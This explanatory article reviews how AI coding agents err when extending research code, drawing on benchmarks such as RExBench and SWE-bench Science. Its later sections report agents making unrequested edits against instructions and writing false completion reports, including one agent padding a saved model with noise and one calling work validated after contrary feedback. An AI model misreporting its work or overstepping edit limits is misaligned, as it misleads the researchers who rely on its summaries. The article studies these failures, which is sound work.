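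The best agent, GPT-6.1-Sol in Codex, met every requirement in about two-thirds of its runs. On average it passed 92.7% of the items on a task's checklist, and 47 of its 76 failed runs missed only one or two items.

Many failures came from inherited requirements, which the researcher had set earlier or which were in the project's files. When Lin and colleagues counted only the requirements in the current request and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of tasks. When inherited requirements counted too, their pass rates fell to 40%, 32% and 28%. The drop alone proves little, because adding requirements can only lower a strict score. But the three models' scores now differed by up to 12 points, a difference that a test in a tidy repository could have missed.

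In one of these failures, the CylindFormer repair described earlier, DeepSeek kept a component called KPConv. This component should combine information from neighbouring points, but DeepSeek's version processed each point separately. In another failure, DeepSeek adapted a document search system so that different datasets shared one index, although the project needed to keep them separate.

A language model graded the checklists, which adds some uncertainty to the results. When Lin and colleagues compared two other models as graders, the models agreed on 92.8% of items. That is decent agreement for a single item, but a task has about 16 items and fails if any one of them fails. The exact pass rates are therefore less certain than the ranking. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with every grader on the 20 tasks the team compared.

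The seven models also did much worse at some stages of research than others. On average, they met all the requirements for data and software setup in 86% of the tasks that had any, compared with 59% for designing experiments and 57% for running them. Setup problems usually produce an error message, but a comparison that gives one method more computing time than another still produces a result, so the agent has to notice that it is unfair.

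## Why does code that runs so often test the wrong thing?

A silent error makes a program's result wrong without stopping the program, so it is easier to miss than a crash. For example, Python prints an error message if a file is missing, but not if the code averages the wrong column of a table. In RExBench, about half of the programs that the stronger agents got running in OpenHands gave wrong results.

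### What made programs crash

Edwards and colleagues counted the causes of crashes in 2,520 attempts, covering 14 combinations of model and framework and all three hint settings. The most common was Python's ValueError (285 cases), which occurs when a function gets a value it can't use, such as an invalid parameter. Another 274 attempts ended with an empty patch because the agent hadn't changed any code, and 207 programs looked for a file that didn't exist.

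Missing files were mainly a problem in aider, with 175 cases to OpenHands' 32. Unlike aider, OpenHands let an agent check a path before using it. The stronger models also rarely wrote invalid Python. In OpenHands, the three Claude models made no syntax or indentation errors in 540 attempts, while o1 made 39 in 180. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) also reports that as models improve, low-level bugs become rarer and mistakes of logic or meaning become more prominent, but it had limited evidence on the newest models of the time.

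A crash can still lead to a false conclusion if the agent blames the method. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an agent that concluded a method didn't scale because the program ran out of memory. The program was building a huge matrix that it didn't need. Once that matrix was replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

### What experts found in the faulty programs

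Finding a silent error takes more work because somebody has to read all of the agent's edits. Edwards and colleagues did this for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, and found about twice as many logic mistakes as wrong values. A wrong value might be an incorrect training setting, or an index that points to the wrong item in a list. An index past the end of the list would have crashed the program.

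Most of the mistakes were small. Of 24 cases, 16 needed only a short local fix, four needed changes to the logic in one part of the code, and four needed revisions throughout. Many of the eight harder cases came from edits nobody had asked for.

A short fix can still take a long time to find. The experts could rate only the errors whose cause they had identified, which was not all of them. Without hints, the two agents produced 42 programs that ran but gave wrong results, and only 24 were rated. If the rest are the ones nobody could explain, hard cases are probably more common than the one in six found among the rated errors.

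Newer agents also seem to copy numbers more reliably than they implement methods. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had 12 agents write code from scratch for 30 machine learning papers. It split the papers' requirements into 1,491 specific claims, and GPT-5.5 graded from 0 to 1 how faithfully the code implemented each one. These grades matched a human check about 87% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 on numerical details, 0.29 on methods and formulas, and 0.20 on the experimental protocol, which includes datasets, baselines and metrics. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent can copy a number, while a protocol involves many smaller decisions that all have to be right.

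Across all 12 agents, 40.8% of the claims that scored zero had code with recognisable names but the wrong content. Another 16.2% had only a placeholder. Those shares are rough because Hu and colleagues sorted the grader's explanations by keyword. They also didn't run the code, so some of it may have crashed.

### When a fallback value hides the mistake

Some RExBench agents wrote code that hid a mistake by preventing the crash it would have caused. In Python, a programmer can put code that might fail in a "try" block and an alternative in an "except" block, which runs only if the first block fails. The alternative can supply a default, called a fallback value, to replace the missing result.

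In the Mission Impossible extension, which alters the grammar of English sentences, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 made the same mistake, both in OpenHands:

1. The agent's code used ParentedTree, a class in the language library nltk for storing a sentence's grammatical structure, incorrectly.
2. This raised a ValueError, which would normally have stopped the program.
3. The agent had put the code in a try block, so the except block ran instead.
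4. The except block returned the parse tree (the diagram of the sentence's structure) from the original paper.
5. The script carried on with the old tree and ran to the end.

Edwards and colleagues don't say how the agents misused the class, but one rule is easy to break. A phrase in a ParentedTree can have only one parent, so attaching it somewhere new without first detaching it raises a ValueError. Whatever the mistake was, a test run without the except block would have exposed it immediately. Without hints, six of the two agents' ten programs for this task ran, and only one gave the right result.

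In the Explain then Translate extension, a default value hid GPT-5's mistake, even without an except block. The agent had to measure the complexity of programming problems with a library called radon, but its code looked in the wrong place for the library's output and found no function there. The code then used the default complexity GPT-5 had written for that case, 0.0, and the final results were identical to those of the original experiment.

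A cyclomatic complexity of zero is impossible, because even a function with no branches has a complexity of 1. Printing the complexity scores would have shown that something was wrong, but the final results looked normal. Three of GPT-5's four programs that ran for this task gave the right results without hints, so it could use the library correctly.

Here is an invented example of how a fallback value can produce a false finding. The experiment is meant to test whether a model does worse when the verb comes at the end of each sentence:

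```python
def move_verb(sentence):
    try:
        return put_verb_last(parse(sentence))  # always raises ValueError
    except ValueError:
        return sentence                        # fallback: no change

normal  = accuracy(model, sentences)
altered = accuracy(model, [move_verb(s) for s in sentences])
print("Drop in accuracy:", normal - altered)   # prints 0.0
```

The try block keeps this program from crashing on the first sentence, but the program then measures the model's accuracy twice on the same normal sentences and compares the results. If the model gives the same answers each time, the drop in accuracy is exactly zero. A researcher could easily read that as evidence that the model doesn't depend on word order.

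An exact zero might make somebody suspicious. The problem is harder to spot if the function fails on only some of the sentences. If it fails on a fraction *f* of them, and those sentences are otherwise typical, then on average

measured drop = (1 − *f*) × true drop

Suppose the true drop is 10 points and the function fails on 30% of sentences. The program would then report a drop of 7 points, which is believable and in the expected direction.

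Returning a default after an error is often sensible in ordinary software. A shopping site that can't load its recommendations should still show the rest of the page. In an experiment, though, the default becomes part of the data. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes swallowed errors and optimistic return values as a consistent tendency of coding models, and suggests that they arise because a crash looks like the worst possible outcome. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on engineers' impressions from practice, which can't establish the cause. The RExBench agents had another reason to guard against crashes, since they couldn't run Python to check whether a call worked.

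A silent error can also make a result look too good. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studies AI research agents, describes an agent in a competition to predict which of two chatbots' answers people prefer, or whether they call it a tie. The agent's code was supposed to label these outcomes 0, 1 and 2, and was commented as if it did, but it used text labels such as "winner_model_a" instead. The scoring function was written for whole numbers, and the mismatch led to a reported loss of 0.0. A real loss of zero would require the model to predict every outcome correctly with complete certainty.

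The agent was searching many candidate programs for the lowest loss, so it took this one as the best. Searching makes such errors more dangerous because it selects for them. If 1% of candidates had a bug like this, and the bugs were independent, a search through 100 candidates would have a 63% chance of including at least one buggy program.

### Do stronger models make more silent errors?

Edwards and colleagues report six silent errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands and 24 for the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. The task results in the same paper show a smaller rise, from 11 to 21 without hints, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

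The number of silent errors can rise simply because more programs run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 27 of its 60 programs to run and Claude 4 Sonnet got 41, so the newer model had more chances to be silently wrong. A fairer comparison divides by the number that ran:

share wrong = (programs that ran − correct programs) / programs that ran

For Claude 4 Sonnet, this is (41 − 20) / 41, or 51%. The same calculation for every model in OpenHands, without hints, gives:

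| Model | Release | Ran | Ran but wrong | Share of running programs that were wrong | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 27 | 11 | 41% | 25% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 22 | 17 | 77% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 41 | 21 | 51% | 53% |
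| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 37 | 21 | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | 42 | 20 | 48% | 61% |

The figures for Claude 4.5 Opus leave out Instruction Tuning, where its published success rate is higher than its execution rate.

Code that ran was most often wrong when the weakest models wrote it. Among the stronger models, no clear trend appears. The share of running programs that were wrong was 10 percentage points higher for Claude 4 Sonnet than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the standard error of that difference is about 12 points, even assuming independent attempts.

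Much of the apparent rise also comes from differences in which tasks each model's code ran on. More than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's running programs were for COGS, Explain then Translate and Othello, the three extensions that agents found easiest. Claude 4 Sonnet got more code running on the hard tasks, where a running program was more likely to be wrong. Excluding the three easiest tasks and Instruction Tuning for every model, 8 of 8 running programs were wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 19 of 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 20 of 24 for GPT-5 and 18 of 27 for Claude 4.5 Opus. These numbers are too small for me to infer a trend, but I see no sign in them that a better model's running code is less reliable on a given task.

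As models write code that crashes less often, silent errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures, rising from 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A researcher with a stronger agent will see fewer failures, but a smaller share of them will come with an error message.

The agent framework also affects how often code that runs is wrong. In aider, 24 of the 25 GPT-5 programs that ran were wrong, compared with 21 of 37 in OpenHands. An agent that can search the repository has a better chance of finding out what the experiment requires.

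Missing information seems to cause many silent errors. When Edwards and colleagues gave the agents hints about where to look, the share of running programs that were wrong fell from 41% to 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 51% to 37% for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 57% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 48% to 27% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Part of the improvement came from one task, Entity Tracking, where the hints turned crashes into correct results, but the share fell for all four models even when that task was excluded.

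### Silent errors in newer agents

Tests from 2026 suggest that crashes are now a minor problem for the best agents. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) sorted the errors that agents made on 119 engineering tasks in scientific software. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, made 58 errors in the science or the repair itself, such as using the wrong mathematical definition or fixing only the immediate case. Only four other failures came from running or evaluating the code. The two weaker models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made 77 and 91 scientific or repair errors. Claude Code normally lets a model run its program and fix crashes before it finishes, so most of the remaining errors would be ones that don't crash the program.

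Silent problems also outnumbered crashes among weaker agents. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one attempt each at reproducing a result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers. A language model labelled the main problem in each run. In 68 runs, the agent never launched an experiment, couldn't install the software, or failed before getting any number. In 147 runs, it carried out the wrong experiment, measured the wrong released file, or rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers. Another 76 runs followed the right procedure but missed the published result, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't say how many of those misses were the agent's fault.

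The two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to rebuild a method without checking it, but no less likely to measure the wrong file, such as the wrong version of a trained model. The papers caused some of the confusion, since seven of them described settings that differed from those released with the model. An agent that extends such a repository has to notice the contradiction before it can choose the right baseline.

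A stronger agent can make silent errors rarer when the code already exists and the agent only has to run it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports that one agent gave a wrong answer in about a quarter of the tasks it completed, and at least one wrong answer in more than half of the papers it completed. That agent must be GPT-5.3-Codex, because Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right in at least 71% of papers, whichever programming language the papers used. An extension leaves more room for mistakes because the agent also has to write part of the experiment.

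### Why a test run often misses the problem

Running the code helps an agent only if the agent can recognise a bad result. In *PRBench*, the physics benchmark, some programs finished without an error message but produced no data. The agents almost never traced the odd output to its cause. They usually accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases made up results.

Short trial runs didn't help much in RECLAIM either. Agents tried the experiment at a reduced scale in 45 of the 73 successful runs (62%) and 148 of the 299 labelled failures (49%). A trial on a few examples can reveal a missing package or a wrong path, but a program that measures the wrong model will run as smoothly in the trial as in the full experiment.

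Hu and colleagues argue that frameworks such as OpenHands give agents the wrong kind of feedback, because it helps them fix execution errors when the real problem is that their code doesn't follow the paper faithfully. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.277 in OpenHands and 0.272 in a much simpler framework. But the simpler framework also had a shell, so its agents may have run code too. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of execution feedback, though the argument is sound.

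Running an agent on the same task several times won't necessarily expose its mistake. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks from established Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Mehta attributes this to the model misreading the problem in the same way each time. The five failed patches for a task resembled each other far more than patches for unrelated tasks did.

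That comparison is too easy to pass, since any two patches for the same bug tend to edit the same files. The average textual similarity was 0.27 among GPT-5's failed patches and 0.29 among its patches in general. If both figures use the same measure, the failed patches weren't unusually alike. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the model, which could then fail in different ways. Either way, completing five attempts was no evidence that any of them was right.

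Confirming that the code gives the same answer twice doesn't help much either. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to rebuild roughly 315 finance studies and test how much their results depended on the choice of method. The first audit found errors serious enough to make the estimates unreliable in 49 of them. After repairs, a script reran the code for every paper and got an identical report. Yet 13 papers still had unresolved problems that could change their estimates.

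Researchers make silent errors too. *scicode-lint* (2026), a tool that looks for such errors in scientific Python code, cites a 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found data leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. Leakage means that information from the test data gets into training, which makes a model look better than it is. The program still runs normally. Agents learn to program partly from code that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of these habits. We don't know how their error rate on RExBench compares with a researcher's, because no independent group of people has attempted the 12 extensions from the same instructions.

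## How do an agent's edits upset the rest of the repository?

An agent can write its part of an extension correctly and still spoil the experiment by changing something another script relies on. Research code contains many hidden dependencies, which are undocumented details that two parts of a repository must share. For example, an evaluation script may work only because the training script saves its results under a certain name. Whoever wrote both scripts knows this, but an agent editing one of them may not.

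### Details that scripts share

File paths are the simplest case. Suppose a training script saves its accuracy to results/scores.csv and a plotting script reads that file. An agent adds the date to the file name so that new runs don't overwrite old ones. If there is no old scores.csv in the folder, the plotting script crashes. If there is one, the script plots the old results as if they came from the new experiment. Changing a file's format can cause similar problems. A script that reads accuracy from the third column will read something else after an agent inserts a column to its left.

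Language model experiments also depend on a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Each model is trained with a particular tokenizer's numbering. Many repositories save the numbered text to disk to avoid tokenizing it again. If an agent switches to a model with a different tokenizer but the code still loads the saved numbers, those numbers will correspond to the wrong pieces of text. The program crashes only if a number is too large for the new model's vocabulary.

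Several experiments often share one prompt template, the fixed wording around each test question. An agent that rewords the template for its own experiment also changes the other experiments. Even a space at the end of the template can matter, because many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it.

Classifiers output numbers, which the code translates into class names, often by numbering the names in alphabetical order. Cat, dog and horse, for example, become 0, 1 and 2. If an agent adds bird to the data, bird becomes 0 and the other numbers each go up by one. A model trained before the change still outputs 0 for a cat, but the evaluation code now treats 0 as bird, so it scores every previously correct answer as wrong.

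The train-test split is just as easy to change by accident. Many scripts shuffle the examples with a fixed seed and take the first 80% for training. If an agent removes a few duplicates before the shuffle, the same seed produces a different split. A model saved from an earlier run will have trained on about 80% of the new test examples, so its test accuracy will probably be too high.

Editing a shared configuration file for one experiment can change others. An agent whose new model runs out of memory might halve the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. If the baseline reads the same file, it will also train with the smaller batch size the next time anyone runs it.

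Even with a fixed seed, results depend on the order in which a program uses its random numbers. If an agent adds code that prints three randomly chosen examples before the program creates the network, the network starts from different values and the run no longer repeats the earlier one. Wolter and Veeramacheneni explain that the JAX library makes programmers handle the random number generator's state explicitly, while setting a seed is optional in PyTorch. If each part of a program has its own random state, an extra draw in one part needn't disturb the others.

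### Why the code keeps running

In most of these examples the program still gets data of the right type, and Python can't detect that the label 0 used to mean cat. An automated test could compare the labels before and after an edit, but few research repositories have one.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni give good reasons for the shortage of tests. Running a neural network inside a test can be slow and take a lot of compute, its correct output is often not clearly defined, and results can vary from run to run. Researchers competing to publish also leave tests out to save time, which Wolter and Veeramacheneni accept probably works on small, short-term projects. The person who wrote the code can often manage without tests because they remember what depends on what, but an agent starting a new session has no such memory.

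### Two unrequested edits in RExBench

Edwards and colleagues describe two cases of over-editing that broke a hidden dependency.

In the Re-reading extension, which tests a prompting strategy on arithmetic problems, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet changed a metadata field in one of the repository's .yml configuration files. Metadata usually only describes a file, but one experimental condition used this field as part of its input, so the edit changed the experiment. Without hints, four of this agent's five programs ran and none gave the right result, though the paper doesn't report how many of them contained this edit.

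In the VariErr-NLI extension, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the path of an output file that the evaluation scripts needed to compute the final scores. The scripts couldn't find the results, so the agent would have failed even if its experiment had been perfect.

The Re-reading metadata edit is the more worrying of the two because the results are in the right place and nothing suggests that one condition had a different input. When a results file has moved, a researcher will look for it and probably find it in a few minutes. Edwards and colleagues also found agents changing irrelevant flags and prompts, and adding faulty error handling, which can hide a mistake behind a fallback value.

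The agents made these edits even though the task instructions restricted changes, as in WinoDict, where the agent was told to keep everything else unchanged. Edwards and colleagues conclude that such an instruction is "insufficient". They didn't run the tasks without it, so it may have prevented other unrequested edits. The agent may also have treated its edit as necessary for the extension, and an instruction to avoid unnecessary edits wouldn't have stopped it then.

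### How a one-point gain can look like a three-point loss

Here is an example with invented numbers. A published method scores 80%. A researcher asks an agent to add a new method, which is truly 1 point better. The agent implements it correctly but also rewords the shared prompt template, and the new wording costs both methods 4 points:

| | Original template | Altered template |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 80% | 76% |
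| New method | 81% | 77% |

The agent's run gives 77%. The researcher compares this with the published 80% and concludes that the new method loses 3 points. A 4-point effect is plausible because moving the definition within the prompt had a larger effect in the original WinoDict study.

If the researcher reruns the published method in the edited repository, it scores 76%, and the new method's 1-point gain reappears. But in the original setup, the published method should score 80% and the new one 81%, so the researcher can't fairly put the new method's 77% in a table beside results that other people got with the original template. The gap between 76% and 80% is still a useful sign that something else has changed.

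Rerunning the baseline gives the right gain only if the altered template affects both methods equally:

measured gain = true gain + (template's effect on the new method − template's effect on the baseline)

The template has no effect on the published baseline, so comparing against it gives a measured gain of 1 + (−4 − 0) = −3. Comparing against the rerun baseline gives 1 + (−4 + 4) = 1. But if the new wording cost the new method 6 points and the baseline only 4, the rerun would give 1 + (−6 + 4) = −1, and the better method would still look worse. To measure the gain under the original conditions, the researcher has to restore the original template and run the new method again.

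An accidental edit can also raise the score. If the new wording added 4 points, the new method would score 85% and seem to beat the published result by 5 points. This mistake may be more dangerous, because researchers are more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a welcome one.

### How much do agents over-edit?

Two cases from RExBench can't show how common the problem is. Ordinary software is easier to study because it has more tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote for general software tasks. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

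On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Of these unneeded blocks, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself, and hardly any were left over from debugging, so deleting stray print statements wouldn't solve the problem.

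Human developers' patches also contained unneeded code, 13.6% by the same measure, which is slightly more than in the agents' patches. A stricter measure that also accounted for behaviour outside the tests reversed the order, with agents 4.5 percentage points worse. Agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers, but on these tasks most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. I see no strong evidence here that agents over-edit more than people do. However, the study included only successful patches, so it would have excluded any patch that broke something the tests covered.

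*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) sorted 530 excessive repairs by five leading models. All the repairs passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. About 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the program's outputs, its side effects or the data passed to it. These percentages come only from repairs with many excess edits, so they don't show how often models make such changes overall. Still, the VariErr-NLI evaluation broke because of a changed output.

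Deleting code carries a similar risk. *RepoClean* (2026) asked agents to remove obsolete code from general software, and all seven models made previously passing test files fail. An agent's own tests can repeat its mistake. In one task, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking for smaller edits helps. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, prompts to preserve existing code consistently reduced excess edits by Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open-weight models. But *Refine After Generation* (2026) found little benefit among systems that repair whole repositories. Systems explicitly told to make minimal patches changed 209% more than the reference solution, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. The systems may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the instruction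 was useless, but it agrees with what Edwards and colleagues saw in research code.

### When an agent changes too little

An agent can also break a hidden dependency by stopping too soon. In the animal example, adding the bird class would have been fine if the agent had also retrained the model.

*SWE-bench Science*, an August 2026 benchmark of scientific software, includes many problems like this. One task concerns Osprey, a program for analysing magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue. The agent has to correct the polarity of some signals everywhere the program processes them, not just in a single data loader.

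Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result, passing all the hidden tests on 47.9% of tasks, while its average score on the tests it could see was 96.6%. Of its 58 scientific or repair errors, 21 were incomplete repairs, in which the edited code looked plausible by itself but didn't fit the rest of the system. Incomplete repairs made up 48 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 91 errors of these kinds.

Agents broke existing features less often. On average, 95% to 98% of the hidden tests that passed before the edits still passed afterwards, depending on the agent. These averages are slightly inflated because a task with no such tests counts as 100%. Still, the agents' main difficulty was evidently finishing the repair across the whole program.

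Agents leave the same kind of gap in general software. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on upgrading the outside packages a program uses and repairing whatever the upgrade broke. The agents often updated only some of the affected files.

Changes that affect many files seem to be harder in general. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, analysed 14,922 runs by six agents on 2,487 general software tasks. One of their measures is how evenly the reference solution spreads its changes across files:

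spread = −(1 / log₂ *n*) × Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *n* is the number of files changed and *p*ₖ is the share of the changed lines in file *k*. If a solution changes 100 lines across two files, the spread is 1 when the lines are split 50/50 and about 0.47 when they are split 90/10. A solution in a single file has a spread of 0.

Agents tended to succeed on tasks with less spread, and in code with fewer connections to the rest of the program. Shayanfar and colleagues measured seven features of a solution, and spread had the strongest association with success for all six agents. They don't claim that spread causes failure, since tasks with more spread may be harder for other reasons.

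Shayanfar and colleagues measure connections by counting how often one Python module imports another, which would also miss many of the connections that matter in a research repository. Two scripts may share a results file or depend on the same class order without either importing the other. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks such links, and an agent that searches only for imports before making an edit would overlook them too.

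### What happens after several extensions?

Researchers often ask for one extension after another, and each new request builds on the agent's earlier edits. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested this in general software by giving ten current models chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent had to work from the code it had left behind.

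A request broke a previously passing test in 23% of attempts with Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate of any model, and in 43% with Kimi K3, the highest. If each request in the chain carries the same independent risk, these rates correspond to about 1.3% and 2.8% per request, so a single request seldom broke anything that the tests covered. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. In a research repository without tests, no test failures would have warned anyone of the damage.

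Some edits cause trouble only later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3. The human developer had defined replacements for some old Python 2 names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests. When the agent later had to change how the program handled weekdays, eight of ten tests failed because unrelated code used names that the agent's version had never defined. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent because the failing code came from later human commits that relied on the developer's solution. But a colleague's new code could cause the same problem in a shared research repository.

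Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write a general program from scratch and then extend it repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests. Orlanski and colleagues report three success rates:

- **Core:** the program passes the tests for features that the current specification explicitly mentions or shows.
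- **Isolated:** it passes all the tests for the current checkpoint, including error handling and cases that the specification doesn't show.
- **Strict:** it passes all of those and every test from earlier checkpoints.

The best strict score in the paper was GPT-5.5's 14.8%. The scores for newer models come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, run by a company that helped fund the benchmark:

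| Model, in 2026 | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort setting | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort setting | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |

Most of the gap between core and strict comes from the agent failing requirements of the current specification, not from breaking its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 136 checkpoints and the strict standard at 32. At 74 of the 104 checkpoints where it passed core but not strict, it failed some other requirement of the current specification. At the remaining 30, it met all the new requirements but failed at least one old one. Not all of those 30 are cases of new damage, because a requirement that the agent never met at one checkpoint can keep failing at the next.

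The code also became harder to change as the agents extended it. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Warning the agents against bloated code in the prompt made the first versions cleaner, but the code usually still got worse with each extension. The warning didn't raise the strict score for any of the three models tested.

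In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pieces of code. Anyone who later changes how the options work has to find and edit all seven pieces, so the agent has created a hidden dependency.

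## How often is partial work reported as complete?

A researcher who delegates an extension will usually read the agent's closing summary before its code, and may never read the code. If the summary claims more than the code did, the researcher can mistake an unfinished experiment for a finished one. In ordinary software projects, more than a third of agents' work reports contain at least one claim that the session records don't support. There is less evidence from machine learning research, and most of it concerns agents that write whole papers.

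### Four ways to overstate an experiment

Suppose an agent finishes the WinoDict extension and writes, "All three frequency groups evaluated, with correct inflection" (an invented example). This summary could be wrong in several ways.

The agent may have skipped a component, such as the inflection step, so that some sentences contain "carry" where they need "carried". Or it may have written a placeholder, such as a function called "inflect" that returns every word unchanged. Anyone who searches the code for the inflection step will find that function and may not check what it does.

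The agent may also have run a smaller experiment than the researcher asked for, such as 20 puzzles instead of 180. This is fine if the agent discloses it in the summary. But at 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 points with 20 puzzles and 3 points with 180, so a researcher who doesn't know about the cut will greatly overestimate how precise the result is. Undisclosed cuts to the number of random seeds, the amount of training data or the model size can mislead in the same way.

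In the worst case, the agent never tested the rare words and typed a plausible accuracy into res_bottom.json.

RExBench can't show how often agents report partial work as complete, because Edwards and colleagues score only an agent's code, not its account of the code. A failed attempt gets the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 58% of its attempts in OpenHands, but that is not its rate of false reporting. Some of those failures were silent errors, which an agent could report as successes in good faith.

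### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports against the preceding commands, outputs and edits. They drew sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the evidence. The figure covers a mixture of sessions, so it isn't the rate for any particular model.

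Judging from the study's accuracy figures for an automatic checker, about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. Unfaithful claims can add up in a long report, and 57 of the 435 reports had at least three.

The definition is also broad, covering both unsupported claims that might turn out to be true and trivial errors, such as reporting 14 to-do files when there were 10.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 other claims by type of error. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 235 (69%) overstated the success of the task, including 110 in which the agent called something complete although a required part was missing. Users can only challenge errors they notice, so the mix may be different in reports that nobody questions.

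In one such case, a developer wanted to choose a domain from a dropdown menu instead of typing it. The agent changed one form and the server code, ran a successful build, and reported that all changes were in place, but two other controls on the same page still used text boxes. This false claim was more believable because the edits and the build were real.

In another 56 claims, agents treated an intermediate check as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests an experiment on three examples and reports that the full evaluation works.

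Asking the agent to confirm its work may not reveal that the work is incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item check that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but the developer then got an error when using the feature because the database lacked a required column.

### Did the agent know?

A false report may be an honest mistake or a knowing misreport, and readers often can't tell which from its wording. The log is better evidence because it records what the agent had seen before it wrote the report. If the agent had already seen a test fail, an honest mistake is less likely. Actions that serve only to deceive are even stronger evidence of knowing misreporting. In the DeltaML-Bench solubility run, for example, the agent padded a saved model with noise, which had no honest purpose.

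*AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build and modify other agents. In its building and optimisation tasks, nine final reports made unsupported claims, and all nine said the work was complete. Six of the nine came from tasks that required a new agent, and in four of those six, the coding agent had never run the final version of the code or of the part it vouched for. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the submitted file differed from every version it had run. It may have left a last edit untested because the change seemed harmless.

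Qwen3.6's report is harder to excuse because it described the web-research agent as validated, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had told the model that there were no matching citations. This doesn't prove that the model intended to mislead, since an agent can lose track of earlier feedback in a long session.

Reports that admitted partial completion or failure were more reliable than those that claimed success. All 21 were consistent with the record, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

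Agents also leave out things they could have reported. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. Readers could work out 52.0% of the answers from the agents' reports alone and 92.7% from the full record. A large gap is expected because no report can include everything, but the agents had most of the missing information and would often have given it if asked a specific question.

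Anthropic tests whether a model will mention failures that are already in front of it. The method appears in the June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

1. The testers take transcripts of coding work with visible problems, such as failing tests or missing features.
2. They add a message asking the model to summarise its work, sometimes with praise for doing a great job.
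3. They count the summaries that don't mention the problems.

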